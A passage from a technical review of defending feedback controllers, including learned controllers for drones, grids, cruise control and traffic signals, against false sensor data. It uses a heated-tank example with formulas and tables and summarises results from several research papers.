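The tank shows what happens when the training adversary is too powerful. Suppose that training can adjust only the gain k in the rule u = 10 + k(10 − y). Draughts and warm spells amount to at most 2 units of heating, and the adversary can add a constant bias of up to B degrees. The temperature then settles at most

(2 + kB) / (1 + k)

degrees from the setpoint.

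| Largest bias B allowed in training | Worst error with k = 0 | Worst error with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 degree | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 degrees | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 degrees | 2.0 | 3.6 |

Once B exceeds 2 degrees, the best worst-case policy is k = 0, which does not use the thermometer reading. This leaves the tank without feedback even when nobody is attacking it.

A neural network may fail to learn if the attacks during training are too strong. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that training depends on differences in reward. If every action ends badly, the training program cannot tell better actions from worse ones. How much corruption an agent can withstand also depends on where it is. In their example, an agent has to cross a narrow bridge. It can recover from badly corrupted readings on open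 ground, but the same corruption on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, however long it trains.

Schott and colleagues therefore adjust the strength of the training attack at each state. The attack must leave attainable at least the worst-case return plus a fraction α of the gap between the worst-case and normal returns. If a perfect policy would earn 100 without an attack and zero under the worst attack, α = 0.6 means that 60 must remain attainable. A second network estimates these returns, since nobody knows the perfect policy in advance.

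They tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with three training runs per setting. Networks trained at one fixed attack strength did well at that strength but lost their advantage against much weaker or stronger attacks. Choosing the strength at random during training gave broader protection. The adaptive method with α = 0.6 beat random selection at every attack strength tested and also performed better when there was no attack.

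### Memory and redundant sensors

A controller that uses only one reading at a time has little chance of telling a true value from a false one. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues showed that this weakness can arise even without a neural network. They stored an agent's policy for a small grid as an exact table and let an adversary report a neighbouring square instead of the true one. The agent repeatedly walked into a trap. A policy that used past observations could cope with the same adversary. In their tests with simulated robots, networks with a memory were also often more robust than those without.

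Memory helps the tank's controller because the water cannot change temperature quickly. With the heater at 10 units and the water at 10 degrees, no permitted draught or warm spell can move the temperature by more than 0.2 degrees in a second. If the reading jumps to 12 degrees, a controller with a memory of the previous second can reasonably discount it. A drift of 0.1 degrees per second is harder to discount because a mild warm spell could cause it.

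The theory of such policies is still at an early stage. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that a policy with memory could earn more reward than any policy without it, because it can detect patterns in the false readings. The paper also presents what it calls the first algorithm for finding approximately optimal strategies for both the controller and the attacker in that setting.

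A controller can also use several sensors that measure related quantities, since an attacker may not reach all of them. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) studies this on a simulated cart that balances a pole, where a controller can combine measurements and rely less on suspect ones. The method avoids switching controllers but still needs an attack detector.

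### ARMOR: a drone controller that learns from a better-informed teacher

Dash and colleagues combined memory with several sensors. During training, the simulator provides details that a drone in flight could not have, including which sensor is under attack, how large the attack is, and how long it lasts. A first network, the teacher encoder, condenses these details and the sensor readings into 20 numbers that describe the drone's state. The flight policy learns to fly from those numbers, using proximal policy optimisation.

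A second network, the student encoder, then learns to produce nearly the same numbers from only the last 200 time steps of sensor data. Dash and colleagues also train it to make the policy issue the same commands as it would with the teacher. In flight, the student replaces the teacher and the policy stays unchanged.

The tests used one simulated quadcopter and attacks on five kinds of sensor, including GPS drifts of 1 to 20 metres. A flight counted as a success if the drone finished within 5 metres of its goal. An ordinary learned controller without an encoder crashed every time in the GPS and gyroscope tests. Dash and colleagues mainly compared their controller, which has an encoder, with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a policy against an opponent. A hybrid that included a PID controller crashed more often than either.

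| Attack in the test | RARL: successes / crashes | ARMOR: successes / crashes |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 82% / 0% | 87% / 0% |
| Gyroscope | 78% / 0% | 83% / 0% |
| Slowly growing GPS bias | 63.2% / 18.4% | 80.7% / 0% |
| Gyroscope, after training on GPS attacks only | 0% / 60% | 60% / 0% |
| GPS, after training on gyroscope attacks only | 5% / 70% | 70% / 5% |
| GPS and accelerometer, after training on gyroscope attacks only | 5% / 80% | 55% / 8% |

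The first two rows show that ordinary adversarial training already works well when the test resembles the training. ARMOR's advantage there is about five percentage points, but it is far larger against slow drifts and unfamiliar attacks. Still, 30 to 50 percent of ARMOR's flights failed in tests with unfamiliar attacks, although few of them ended in a crash.

The comparison with RARL may overstate ARMOR's advantage. Zhang and colleagues and *ASGARD* (2026), a paper on protecting drone controllers, both note that the adversary in the original version of RARL applies physical forces to the plant and does not alter the sensor readings. Dash and colleagues describe their RARL policy as trained to withstand sensor perturbations, but they did not test a network with memory that was trained against a learned sensor adversary, which would have been a closer match to ARMOR. They also did not fly a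 real drone, and they leave formal safety guarantees to future work.

### Adversarial training for voltage control

A second study is closer to the industrial plants in this field. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) added 20 solar installations to a standard computer model of a distribution network, the part of the grid that delivers electricity to consumers. The model has 123 buses, or connection points. Once an hour, the learned controller sets inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries to keep voltages within 5 percent of their nominal value while limiting energy losses and wear.

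The simulated attacker knows the controller's weights and can shift each reported voltage by up to 10 percent of nominal, twice the permitted deviation. Chung and Zhang used a quick attack that calculates the false voltages in one step and a stronger one, projected gradient descent (PGD), that refines them over 20 steps. They trained the controller without attacks for the first 1,000 of 9,000 episodes so that it could learn the normal task, then applied attacks with a probability of 0.5.

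They then tested each controller on 50 simulated days. The rewards are sums of penalties, so a value closer to zero is better.

| Training | Reward without an attack | Voltage violations, single-step attack | Voltage violations, PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | −7.11 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Single-step attacks | −6.88 | 0 | 257 |
| PGD attacks | −6.73 | 0 | 0 |

Training against the stronger attack protected the controller from both attacks, while training against the weaker one did not fully protect it. Both kinds of training also improved the reward on days without an attack. Chung and Zhang suggest this is because the attacks made the controller explore a wider range of conditions.

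However, the ordinary controller was a weak baseline. It caused 650 voltage violations even without an attack, which suggests that it had not fully learned the task. The study compared learned controllers only with one another, so it does not show how a conventional voltage regulator would have performed.

### A stability proof for attacks on actuators

Neither study proves that its controller keeps the plant stable. An earlier paper, *Deep reinforcement learning control approach to mitigating actuator attacks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, *Automatica*, 2023), attempted such a proof. It adapts soft actor-critic, an algorithm that encourages the policy to keep trying varied actions, so that the critic network also serves as a Lyapunov function. This function is the same kind of quantity as V = z² for the tank, but the network learns it from data.

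Let C be the squared distance between the plant's state and that of an undisturbed reference model, and L the learned function. Training pushes the policy to satisfy

L(next step) − L(now) + βC < 0

where β is a positive constant. If L always lies between two fixed multiples of C, if it falls by at least βC on average, and if the plant's behaviour settles into a regular statistical pattern, the plant's state converges exponentially to its target, again on average.

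The proof depends on conditions that training does not verify for every state, because training enforces the inequality only on average over stored samples. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the controller can fail in situations it has not encountered.

Most importantly, the proof covers a different attack, in which the attacker adds a bounded false signal to the actuator command while the network receives the plant's true state. In simulations of a satellite and a robot arm, the network performed better than a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, but a PD controller has no integral term to remove a constant offset. Researchers might extend the method to false sensor readings, but the study provides no evidence about them.

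### Attacks that nobody trained for

Critics of adversarial training object that it protects only against the attacks its designers thought of, and considerable evidence supports them. RARL almost never succeeded against a new type of sensor attack, and the voltage controller trained on single-step attacks broke its limits under PGD. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites 2023 work by Korkmaz, which found that even the best robustly trained game-playing agents remained vulnerable to some changes in their input. *ASGARD* cites an experiment on command attacks in which further training reduced the attacker's success but did not eliminate it.

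Better training narrows the gap. Schott's group obtained broader protection by varying attack strength during training, and Chung and Zhang did so by using the stronger of two methods. ARMOR withstood many attacks of a type absent from its training, but it was less effective against attacks on two sensors at once. None of these results covers every false reading an attacker might choose.

### The price in normal operation

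A controller trained to rely less on its sensors may respond too weakly when they are accurate, as the tank's controller does with k = 0. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that robustness need not weaken performance under normal conditions. They prove that the best policy for normal conditions is also the best under attack if a false reading never changes which action is optimal. They consider this assumption mild because exceptions make up a negligible share of states in complex tasks.

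Their proof applies to controllers that choose from a limited set of actions, for which the assumption is plausible. If the tank's heater could only be on or off, the controller would choose the same action at 7 or 8 degrees, and a small bias would change its choice only near the switching temperature. But a well-controlled tank spends most of its time near that temperature. If the heater is continuously adjustable, the assumption fails altogether, because each temperature requires a different output.

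The experimental results are more encouraging than the tank example. In flights without an attack, ARMOR and the ordinary learned controller both reached a reward of about 2,200. The robust voltage controllers and Schott's adaptively trained runner also did well in normal conditions. Training a controller to withstand attack therefore need not worsen its normal performance, at least in simulation and when the training attacks are moderate.

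### Guarantees and the size of the attack

Most mathematical guarantees assume that the false reading stays within B(x), whose size the designer chooses. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) distinguishes defences that improve robustness in tests from methods that certify a minimum level of performance. Certified methods offer more assurance, but a certificate for a bias of up to 2 degrees does not cover a bias of 5. Frozen or replayed readings are not limited to a fixed bound, because the gap between the reading and the plant's true state grows for as long as the plant moves away from the recorded value.

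A defence may still work against a wide range of attack sizes. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the best defences based on diffusion models, a type of generative network, can mitigate attacks of bounded size even when the bound is large.

Another option is to enforce the bound by rejecting impossible readings. On the tank, the heater and a warm spell together can never take the water above 22 degrees, so a simple check could discard any higher value. But an attacker could still report 22 when the water is at 10. That bias of 12 degrees is three times the largest in the table above and far beyond the point at which the best worst-case gain is zero. A tighter check would have to compare each reading with what the plant could plausibly have done since the last one. That requires a model of the plant, which engineers could also use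 to estimate the true reading.

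## The case for repairing or bypassing the false reading

Engineers who favour repair argue that switching controllers leaves the fault in the data. Suppose the tank's only thermometer reads 2 degrees too high. A learned controller trained to hold 10 degrees underheats the water, so an operator switches to the P controller. It receives the same false reading, and the water settles at 8.4 degrees. A PI controller would bring the reading to exactly 10 and the water to 8. If a computer first subtracted the extra 2 degrees, all three controllers would work normally.

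Lu and colleagues classify recovery methods as "shallow" or "deep". Shallow recovery keeps the existing controller and corrects or excludes the bad input, while deep recovery switches to a controller reserved for emergencies, as Simplex does. Of the 30 papers in their survey, 16 used shallow recovery. A designer can also combine the two, because a fallback controller benefits from a repaired reading as much as the main one does.

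### Two situations with identical readings

Repair works only if something in the data gives the attack away. Consider the tank in two situations, both starting at 10 degrees:

- There is no draught and no attack. The thermometer reads 10, and the P controller holds the heater at 10 units.
- The 2-unit draught is blowing, and an attacker adds to each reading exactly the warmth that the water has lost, b(t) = 2(1 − e^(−t/10)). The water cools towards 8 degrees, but the thermometer still reads 10 and the heater stays at 10 units.

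No controller can distinguish these situations, because it receives the same readings in both and therefore issues the same commands. A longer memory, better training or a faster computer would not help. A test pulse from the heater would not help either, because it would warm the water by the same amount in both cases.

In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) prove that, for linear plants, this kind of ambiguity is the only obstacle to recovering the state. If an attacker controls at most q sensors, a computer can always work out the true state unless two different states, each combined with some attack on q or fewer sensors, would produce the same data. Their plant has no unknown draughts, so the two situations differ in starting temperature instead. An attacker can make water at 8 degrees look like water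 at 10 by adding 2 degrees to the reading at first, then reducing the addition at the rate at which the two temperatures would converge.

Ambiguous readings don't always make the plant unsafe. Holding the heater at 10 units keeps the tank within its limits in both situations. The same ambiguity affects whether a Simplex monitor should switch controllers. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a preprint on mobile-phone networks, proves that if a safe and an unsafe course of events produce identical readings, a monitor must either interrupt the safe one or miss the unsafe one. A monitor that allows for every state consistent with the data avoids missing danger but sometimes interrupts the main controller unnecessarily.

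### How many sensors a repair needs

The remedy is more sensors, and Fawzi and colleagues worked out how many. They describe the plant and its sensors by

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x lists the quantities that make up the plant's state, A describes how the state changes in one time step, and C describes what each sensor measures. The list e(t) contains the amounts the attacker adds to the sensor readings. These amounts can be any size, but they affect at most q sensors, and the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. The equations leave out the controller's commands because the computer has them and can account for their effect.

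The computer can correct any attack on q sensors if and only if every pair of distinct possible states would, without an attack, produce different readings on more than 2q sensors over the course of the measurements.

To see why this is necessary, suppose that some difference z shows up in only 2q sensors, which we can split into two groups of q. If the plant's state is zero, an attacker who controls the first group can make those sensors read as if it were z. If the state is z, an attacker who controls the second group can make those sensors read as if it were zero. Both attacks produce the same data, so the computer cannot tell whether the state is zero or z.

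Control engineers call a plant observable if a run of readings determines its state. A speed sensor alone does not make a vehicle's position observable, because two vehicles at different places can travel at the same speed. With q false sensors, the plant has to remain observable after any 2q sensors are removed. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) calls this condition 2s-sparse observability, writing s for q.

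The false sensors must therefore always make up less than half of the total. For almost all choices of A and C, the limit is as high as that rule allows, which means one false sensor out of three or four and two out of five or six. Engineered plants can be exceptions. For example, two separate tanks with three thermometers each have six sensors, but an attacker who takes over two thermometers on the same tank can hide its temperature.

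Extra sensors add protection only if an attacker has to compromise them separately. Three thermometers that send their data through one vulnerable network switch offer no more protection than a single thermometer. Wiring some sensors directly to trusted hardware helps more. With three traffic counters beyond the attacker's reach, Al-Eryani's model network could tolerate six false channels among the rest, up from two. The monitor in that study also did not need a full estimate of the state, because it only had to determine whether the network was on the safe side of a boundary.

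Fawzi and colleagues show that once the computer has a reliable estimate of the true state, engineers can pass it to any standard controller designed to work from that state, so they do not have to design a new controller for attacks. The existing feedback loop also affects how many false sensors the computer can correct. If a local controller has protected wiring and a separate supervisory computer receives the same measurements over a vulnerable network, a suitable choice of the local gains lets the supervisory computer correct the largest possible number.

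### Three thermometers

Suppose three independent thermometers on the tank read 8.0, 8.1 and 11.0 degrees, and an attacker could have compromised at most one. The median, or middle value, is 8.1, while the average is 9.03.

| Value sent to the P controller | Heater command |
|---|---|
| Median, 8.1 degrees | 17.6 units |
| Average, 9.03 degrees | 13.9 units |
| False reading alone, 11.0 degrees | 6 units |

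If the attacker raised the false reading to 1,000 degrees, the average would rise to 339, but the median would still be 8.1. When only one of three thermometers gives a false reading, the median always equals one of the other two readings or lies between them.

The method fails if the attacker controls two thermometers. The same three readings could come from water at 11 degrees and two thermometers that agree on a false value near 8. Agreement is evidence only if compromising two thermometers is much harder than compromising one. With only two thermometers, a disagreement would show that one is wrong, but not which one.

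The median is also a simple case of the general method. The best possible decoder, a program that reconstructs the state from the readings, searches for the smallest set of false sensors that could explain the data. On large plants this search can take too long because the number of combinations grows very quickly, so Fawzi and colleagues use a shortcut that chooses the state with the smallest total disagreement with the sensors. For the three thermometers, the shortcut chooses the median, 8.1, where the total is 3.0 degrees, compared with 3.1 at 8.0 and 5.9 at 11.0. The shortcut is fast, but it can fail where a full search would succeed.

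### Isolating the suspect sensor

Zhou, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2020), in *A Secure Control Learning Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, look for uncorrupted sensors by running many estimators at once, each with data from a different group of sensors. They select a group whose estimate agrees with those of its subgroups. For example, the thermometers reading 8.0 and 8.1 are more consistent than those reading 8.0 and 11.0, because the first pair's average is 0.05 degrees from each reading and the second pair's is 1.5 degrees from each. Explicit equations choose the sensors, and after an alarm, a controller trained by reinforcement learning uses the consistent group's estimate. The paper demonstrates the method on two numerical examples.

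The approach in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* assigns a probability to each possible set of attacked sensors and disables the suspect ones. It also sends the plant a probing command chosen so that the remaining explanations predict different readings. On the tank, five extra units of heat for two seconds would warm the water by 0.9 degrees, and a frozen or replayed reading would not show the rise. Live readings with a constant bias added would pass this test because they would still rise by 0.9 degrees.

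A fast plant also needs estimates quickly, since a late one is of little use. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) calculate safe commands directly from past readings and commands, without reconstructing the whole state. They use cautious limits on a barrier function like the one for the microgrids. In their numerical comparisons, this took less computation than full reconstruction. Because the limits are cautious, the controller may reject some safe commands.

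### Running on a prediction

If no trustworthy sensor remains, a computer can start from the last trusted reading and use a model of the plant to calculate what has happened since. Engineers sometimes call this a software sensor. The calculation drifts from the plant's true state because it cannot include unmeasured disturbances.

How fast the error grows depends on the plant. The next table compares the tank with a chemical reactor that gives off more heat as it warms up. For the reactor, let z be the distance from the setpoint, u − u₀ the heating or cooling that the controller adds to the steady command u₀, and d a disturbance of up to 2 units:

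10 z′ = z + (u − u₀) + d

The positive sign in front of z means the reactor is unstable. If it gets slightly too warm, it keeps warming unless a controller cools it.

| Time since the last trusted reading | Largest prediction error, tank | Largest prediction error, reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.2 degrees | 0.2 degrees |
| 5 seconds | 0.8 degrees | 1.3 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 1.3 degrees | 3.4 degrees |
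| 30 seconds | 1.9 degrees | 38 degrees |

The tank's prediction error never exceeds 2 degrees, so a controller could run on the prediction indefinitely if the model were exact. If the reactor has to stay within 4 degrees of its setpoint, the prediction is good enough for at most 11 seconds. The controller's commands change the real and predicted temperatures by the same amount, so they do not slow the error's growth.

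A recovery controller has to use that time to bring the plant to a state that remains safe without accurate data. For the reactor, this might mean shutting off the chemical supply. Lu and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that has to stop on the shoulder. The time starts at the last trusted reading, not at the alarm, so a late alarm leaves the controller less time to act.

### PID-Piper: a learned backup for a PID controller

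Most drones and rovers already run on PID control. In *PID-Piper* (2021), Dash, Li and colleagues reversed the usual arrangement and used a neural network as the backup. They had found that PID control could overreact to false data. On a real drone, false GPS signals that caused position errors of up to 0.2 metres made the roll command swing between −10 and 20 degrees when it should have stayed near zero.

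The network is an LSTM, which keeps a memory of past inputs. Dash, Li and colleagues trained it on missions without attacks to predict the PID controller's output. They removed inputs that tended to amplify one another's errors, such as raw GPS values, and kept 24 of the original 44. In operation, a monitor adds up the differences between the network's output and the PID controller's. The network takes over when the total passes a threshold, and the PID controller resumes when the outputs agree again.

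Another option is to repair the data and leave the PID controller in charge. In a test on one drone under GPS attack, having a network estimate the drone's state for the PID controller cut the average error in the roll angle from 8.1 degrees to 3.9 degrees. When a network issued the command itself, the error was 0.9 degrees. The PID controller still magnified the error that remained after the repair.

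In 30 simulated missions with GPS or gyroscope attacks, the vehicle using PID-Piper got within 10 metres of its destination 25 times and never crashed or stalled. An earlier method, which gave the PID controller readings from software sensors, succeeded four times, with 11 crashes or stalls. The comparison is not exact, because the earlier method's code was not public and the researchers had to rebuild it. On two real drones and a rover, PID-Piper completed about 87 percent of missions under attack, over distances of 50 metres.

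The backup took over without an attack in three of 30 missions, all of which ended successfully. The paper reports a false-positive rate of zero because it counts only takeovers that made a mission fail.

These results are evidence against assuming that a PID controller is always safer than a network when sensor data is false. They do not show that a network can overcome the ambiguity described above. The researchers excluded both attacks on all sensors at once and persistent, drastic changes to the readings, so some of the network's inputs remained useful. They also did not test inputs designed to mislead the network, although they acknowledge that an attacker with access to the model could create them.

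### TRACER: recovery for adaptive cruise control

*TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a learned recovery method to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car in front. From each set of readings, the method calculates how sharply a standard car-following model would respond to small changes in the gap, the car's speed and the difference in speed between the two cars. It compares these three sensitivities with their ranges in runs without attacks, and starts recovery if one falls outside its range. One network then reconstructs the car's state from the last eight observations, less than a second of data, and a second network chooses the next speed. The researchers trained the second network to imitate normal driving from both clean and noisy data.

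The tests of TRACER simulated six vehicles on a 300-metre ring road, with attacks lasting 30 seconds. Five of the six attack types altered information that the cruise control used, and one altered its acceleration command. Recovery started in all ten trials of each type. It began within 0.1 seconds for every type except the one that froze the speed reading, where it took 8.7 seconds on average because the frozen value was nearly correct at first.

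After recovery, the average gap error ranged from 0.21 to 0.41 metres across the attacks, compared with a normal gap of about 34 metres. Speed error alone would have been a poor measure of success. Against the frozen-speed attack, a Transformer, another type of neural network, had half of TRACER's average speed error (0.06 versus 0.12 metres per second), but its average gap error was 10 metres.

TRACER's tests were less demanding than PID-Piper's. Yang and colleagues did not use a real car, and they note that they have not yet tested coordinated or previously unseen attacks. They also treat the speed of the car in front as known in their equations for updating the recovered gap. On the road, that speed would have to come from a sensor or a radio message that an attacker had not changed.

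### Traffic signals in Hennepin County

A controller can also avoid false data by using no sensor data. Stern and Kiani (2026) tested a learned traffic-signal controller against a fixed timetable in *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, a University of Minnesota report on signals that use data from connected and automated vehicles. They ran 45-minute simulations of four intersections in Hennepin County, Minnesota, using the county's traffic patterns for peak and off-peak hours.

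Each intersection had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each available action. Its state was the number of vehicles arriving and departing in each group of lanes, and its action set which directions got a green light. The reward was the reduction in total waiting time since the previous action. A vehicle counted as waiting if it moved slower than 0.1 metres per second. The researchers trained the networks for ten episodes of 200 steps.

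The fixed-time plan used no live data. It set the length of each green light with Webster's method, which calculates it from typical traffic volumes.

Stern and Kiani then added nonexistent vehicles to the learned controllers' counts at all four intersections. They drew each false count from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, took its absolute value and added it to the data for one randomly chosen signal phase. They tested means of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 vehicles, a range based on the average number of arrivals. They did ten runs for each mean and ten without an attack, and measured the total number of stopped vehicles.

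| Conditions | Learned controller | Fixed-time plan |
|---|---|---|
| Off-peak, true counts | Fewer stopped vehicles than the fixed-time plan | Consistent from run to run |
| Off-peak, false counts | Worse as the attack became stronger | Unaffected |
| Peak, true counts | Unstable, but generally better than the fixed-time plan | Unstable |
| Peak, false counts | Much worse than with true counts | Unaffected by the attack, but still unstable |

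"Unstable" here means that more vehicles arrived than the signals could clear. The report plots the results as curves and gives no totals in its text, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

In *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, an article from CCAT, the transport research centre that funded the project, Stern calls fixed-time signals "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity". That is true of false vehicle counts but not of an intruder who changes the timetable, and the report lists attacks on controller logic among the known threats.

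The study also provides little evidence about a proportional fallback. It compared a controller that used live data with one that did not, and it never switched between them during an attack. An actuated signal, which lengthens the green light when its sensors detect more cars, would have been closer to a P controller. Stern and Kiani note that there are mathematical limits on how much bad data can harm the performance of such signals, but they did not include an actuated signal in the comparison.

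Stern suggests making learned traffic signals more robust by comparing counts from neighbouring intersections and averaging them. The simulations did not test this. It would extend sensor voting to a road network, but a large false count would still shift the average, as the false reading did with the three thermometers.

### What an open-loop fallback gives up

A fixed-time signal is an open-loop controller, meaning it issues commands without measuring the result. It causes unnecessary delays when traffic differs from the expected pattern, for example after a sporting event or during a detour. In the tank, the equivalent is a heater fixed at 10 units. The next table shows where the temperature settles under that setting and under P control with a true reading.

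| Change in conditions | Heater fixed at 10 units | P controller, true reading |
|---|---|---|
| Draught of 2 units | 8.0 degrees | 9.6 degrees |
| Draught of 5 units | 5.0 degrees | 9.0 degrees |
| Heater delivers only 90 percent of its normal output | 9.0 degrees | 9.8 degrees |

If the heater setting is fixed, the draught of 5 units takes the water below its lower limit of 6 degrees. An open-loop fallback therefore needs a reliable bound on disturbances and equipment faults, whereas a P controller can correct for some disturbances and faults that its designer did not expect. But if draughts stay within 2 units, the fixed setting is better against biases above 2 degrees, as in the adversarial-training example.

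This choice is not available for an unstable plant. Suppose the reactor is 0.01 degrees above its setpoint when its controller switches to a fixed command. Even with no disturbance, the deviation grows to 1 degree after 46 seconds and 4 degrees after 60. A sequence of commands calculated in advance would also fail, because it could not depend on whether the reactor was 0.01 degrees too warm or too cold. With a true reading, a P controller with a gain of 4 would make the deviation shrink, since 10 z′ = z − 4z = −3z.

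An unstable plant under attack needs at least one trustworthy measurement of the quantity that is diverging. Without one, the controller has to bring the plant to a state that needs no feedback, for example by landing a drone, before the controller's predictions become inaccurate.

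## How far a false reading can push each controller

When every sensor is suspect, any controller has to run on data that may be false. Switching from a learned controller to a classical one then makes sense only if false readings move the plant less under the classical one. For P and PI control on a simple plant, a short formula gives how far a false reading can move the plant.

### A constant bias

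Suppose the tank's thermometer reads b degrees too high, so that y = x + b, and no draught is blowing. Putting this reading into the P formula and setting x′ to zero shows where the temperature settles:

x − r = −K Kp b / (1 + K Kp)

With K = 1 and Kp = 4, the water temperature shifts by −0.8b. If b = 2, the reading jumps from 10 to 12 degrees and the heater's output drops from 10 units to 2. As the water cools, the reading falls and the heater's output rises again. The water settles at 8.4 degrees, where the thermometer shows 10.4 and the heater delivers the 8.4 units needed to hold that temperature. The loop's time constant is 2 seconds, so about 95 percent of the shift happens within 6 seconds.

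A PI controller settles only when the reading equals the setpoint, so a constant bias of b in the reading brings the water to 10 − b instead of 10. This shift doesn't depend on the gains or the plant, provided that the loop is stable. Adding a derivative term doesn't change where a P or PI controller settles, because a constant bias has zero rate of change.

An attacker who introduces the bias slowly gets the same final shift, and Teixeira and colleagues judge bias attacks by this steady-state effect.

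### Why better accuracy means a larger shift

Both formulas use the reading y only in the difference r − y, so adding 2 degrees to y has the same effect as subtracting 2 degrees from the setpoint r. A controller that normally brings the plant exactly to its setpoint will instead bring it to 2 degrees below it.

Control theory describes this with two quantities. Let P be the plant's response to a command and C the controller's response to an error. The sensitivity, S = 1/(1 + PC), is the share of a disturbance's effect that remains under feedback. The textbook chapter *Controller Design* shows that the complementary sensitivity, T = PC/(1 + PC), is the share of a measurement error that reaches the plant, with its sign reversed. S and T always add to 1.

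For steady signals on the tank under P control, PC is K Kp, S is 0.2 and T is 0.8, so a 2-unit draught shifts the temperature by 0.4 degrees and a 2-degree sensor bias shifts it by 1.6. Integral action removes the draught's effect by reducing S to zero, but it also raises T to 1, and no choice of gains makes both S and T small.

Engineers can live with this because ordinary measurement noise is mostly fast. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare advise making the product of plant and controller small at high frequencies, which does not conflict with the need for accuracy at low frequencies. The tank meets this condition without any special design. If the false part of the reading swings by 2 degrees at 10 radians per second, the water moves by only 0.08 degrees, although the heater swings by 8 units each way. But an attacker can choose a slow error, in the range where a good design has T close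 to 1. Filtering the reading does not help, because a filter that lets the controller correct a lasting draught also passes a lasting bias.

When the attacker alters the heater command instead of the sensor reading, the PI controller does better than the P controller. Adding a constant to the command has the same effect as a draught or a warm spell, so a P controller leaves a fifth of that effect uncorrected and a PI controller removes all of it.

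### A reading that no longer follows the plant

An attacker who adds a constant bias to the temperature reading still leaves the controller some feedback, because the reading falls when the water cools. Holding the reading at a fixed value removes that feedback.

Suppose the thermometer shows 9 degrees regardless of the water's actual temperature. The P controller calculates a constant error of 1 degree, sets the heater to 14 units and keeps it there, and the water warms to 14 degrees, the upper limit of its permitted range. The PI controller starts with the same 14 units, but its integral term adds 0.4 units every second. After 15 seconds the heater is at its maximum of 20, and the water is warming toward 20 degrees. A constant false error therefore produces a constant false command from a P controller, but a PI controller's command keeps growing until something limits the actuator.

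An experiment on hardware supports this. In *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, Umsonst and Sandberg (2021) used a small teaching device with two electric heaters and two temperature sensors, held near 40 °C. One controller estimated the plant's state from the readings and multiplied the estimate by fixed gains, which makes it closer to P than to PI control. The other added integral action. The attacker knew the equations of the plant, the controller and the alarm, and for half an hour sent false readings chosen to raise the temperature as much as possible without setting off the alarm.

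| Controller | Predicted rise | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| Without integral action | 4.79 °C | 3.64 °C |
| With integral action | 9.13 °C | 14.06 °C |

About 2.5 °C of the larger rise came from a preparatory stage of the attack that the prediction left out. Without that stage, the temperature still rose roughly three times as far under the controller with integral action as under the one without it. Umsonst and Sandberg explain that integral action keeps adding up a constant false signal, while the other controller settles at a constant output. They note that the impact was also larger with integral action in an earlier experiment on a water-treatment system.

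The result does not settle which of the two controllers to choose, because the attack on the controller with integral action set off the alarm. This happened because the attacker could not work out the integral's exact stored value. How useful such an alarm is depends on how quickly it leads to a switch.

### What actuator limits change

The tank's heater delivers between 0 and 20 units, so with no draught the water can settle only between 0 and 20 degrees. It therefore cannot settle more than 10 degrees from its setpoint, however large the bias in the reading. The P controller reaches that limit at a bias of 12.5 degrees and the PI controller at 10 degrees.

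A narrower output range gives more protection. If the heater could deliver only 8 to 12 units and draughts stayed within 2, no reading could take warm water outside its limits of 6 and 14 degrees. However, the heater would have less power to counter a stronger draught. *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (2017) covers the general problem by working out which states a linear plant can reach when each command has a fixed maximum size.

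Limits also prolong the effects of an attack on a PI controller that has no protection against windup. Suppose the attacker adds 12 degrees to the reading for ten minutes. Both controllers turn the heater off at once. The P controller then turns it back on at low power, and the water ends up at 0.4 degrees. The PI controller leaves it off, and the water cools to the temperature of its surroundings. Because the thermometer still shows 12, the error persists and the integral term keeps falling, reaching about −520 units by the end of the attack. When true readings return, the P controller immediately applies full power, while the PI controller leaves the heater off for almost two more minutes as its integral recovers.

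### Attacks that vary over time

An attacker can vary the bias over time. If the defender knows only that the size of b never exceeds B, the useful measure is the loop's peak-to-peak gain, which is the largest deviation any such bias can cause, divided by B. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) recommends such measures for attacks because they suit persistent, bounded signals.

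To calculate it, take the loop's response to one very short pulse of false data. Any bias is a series of such pulses, and in a linear loop their effects add up:

x(t) − r = −∫ h(s) b(t − s) ds

Here h(s) is the size of the effect s seconds after a pulse. The worst case is the one in which every pulse pushes in the same direction, so the peak-to-peak gain is the total area under h with all of it counted as positive:

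gain = ∫ |h(s)| ds

For the tank under P control, h(s) = 0.4 e^(−s/2), and the area is 0.8, the same as for a constant bias. Because h never changes sign, drift, noise and irregular jumps can do no more harm than a constant bias of the same maximum size.

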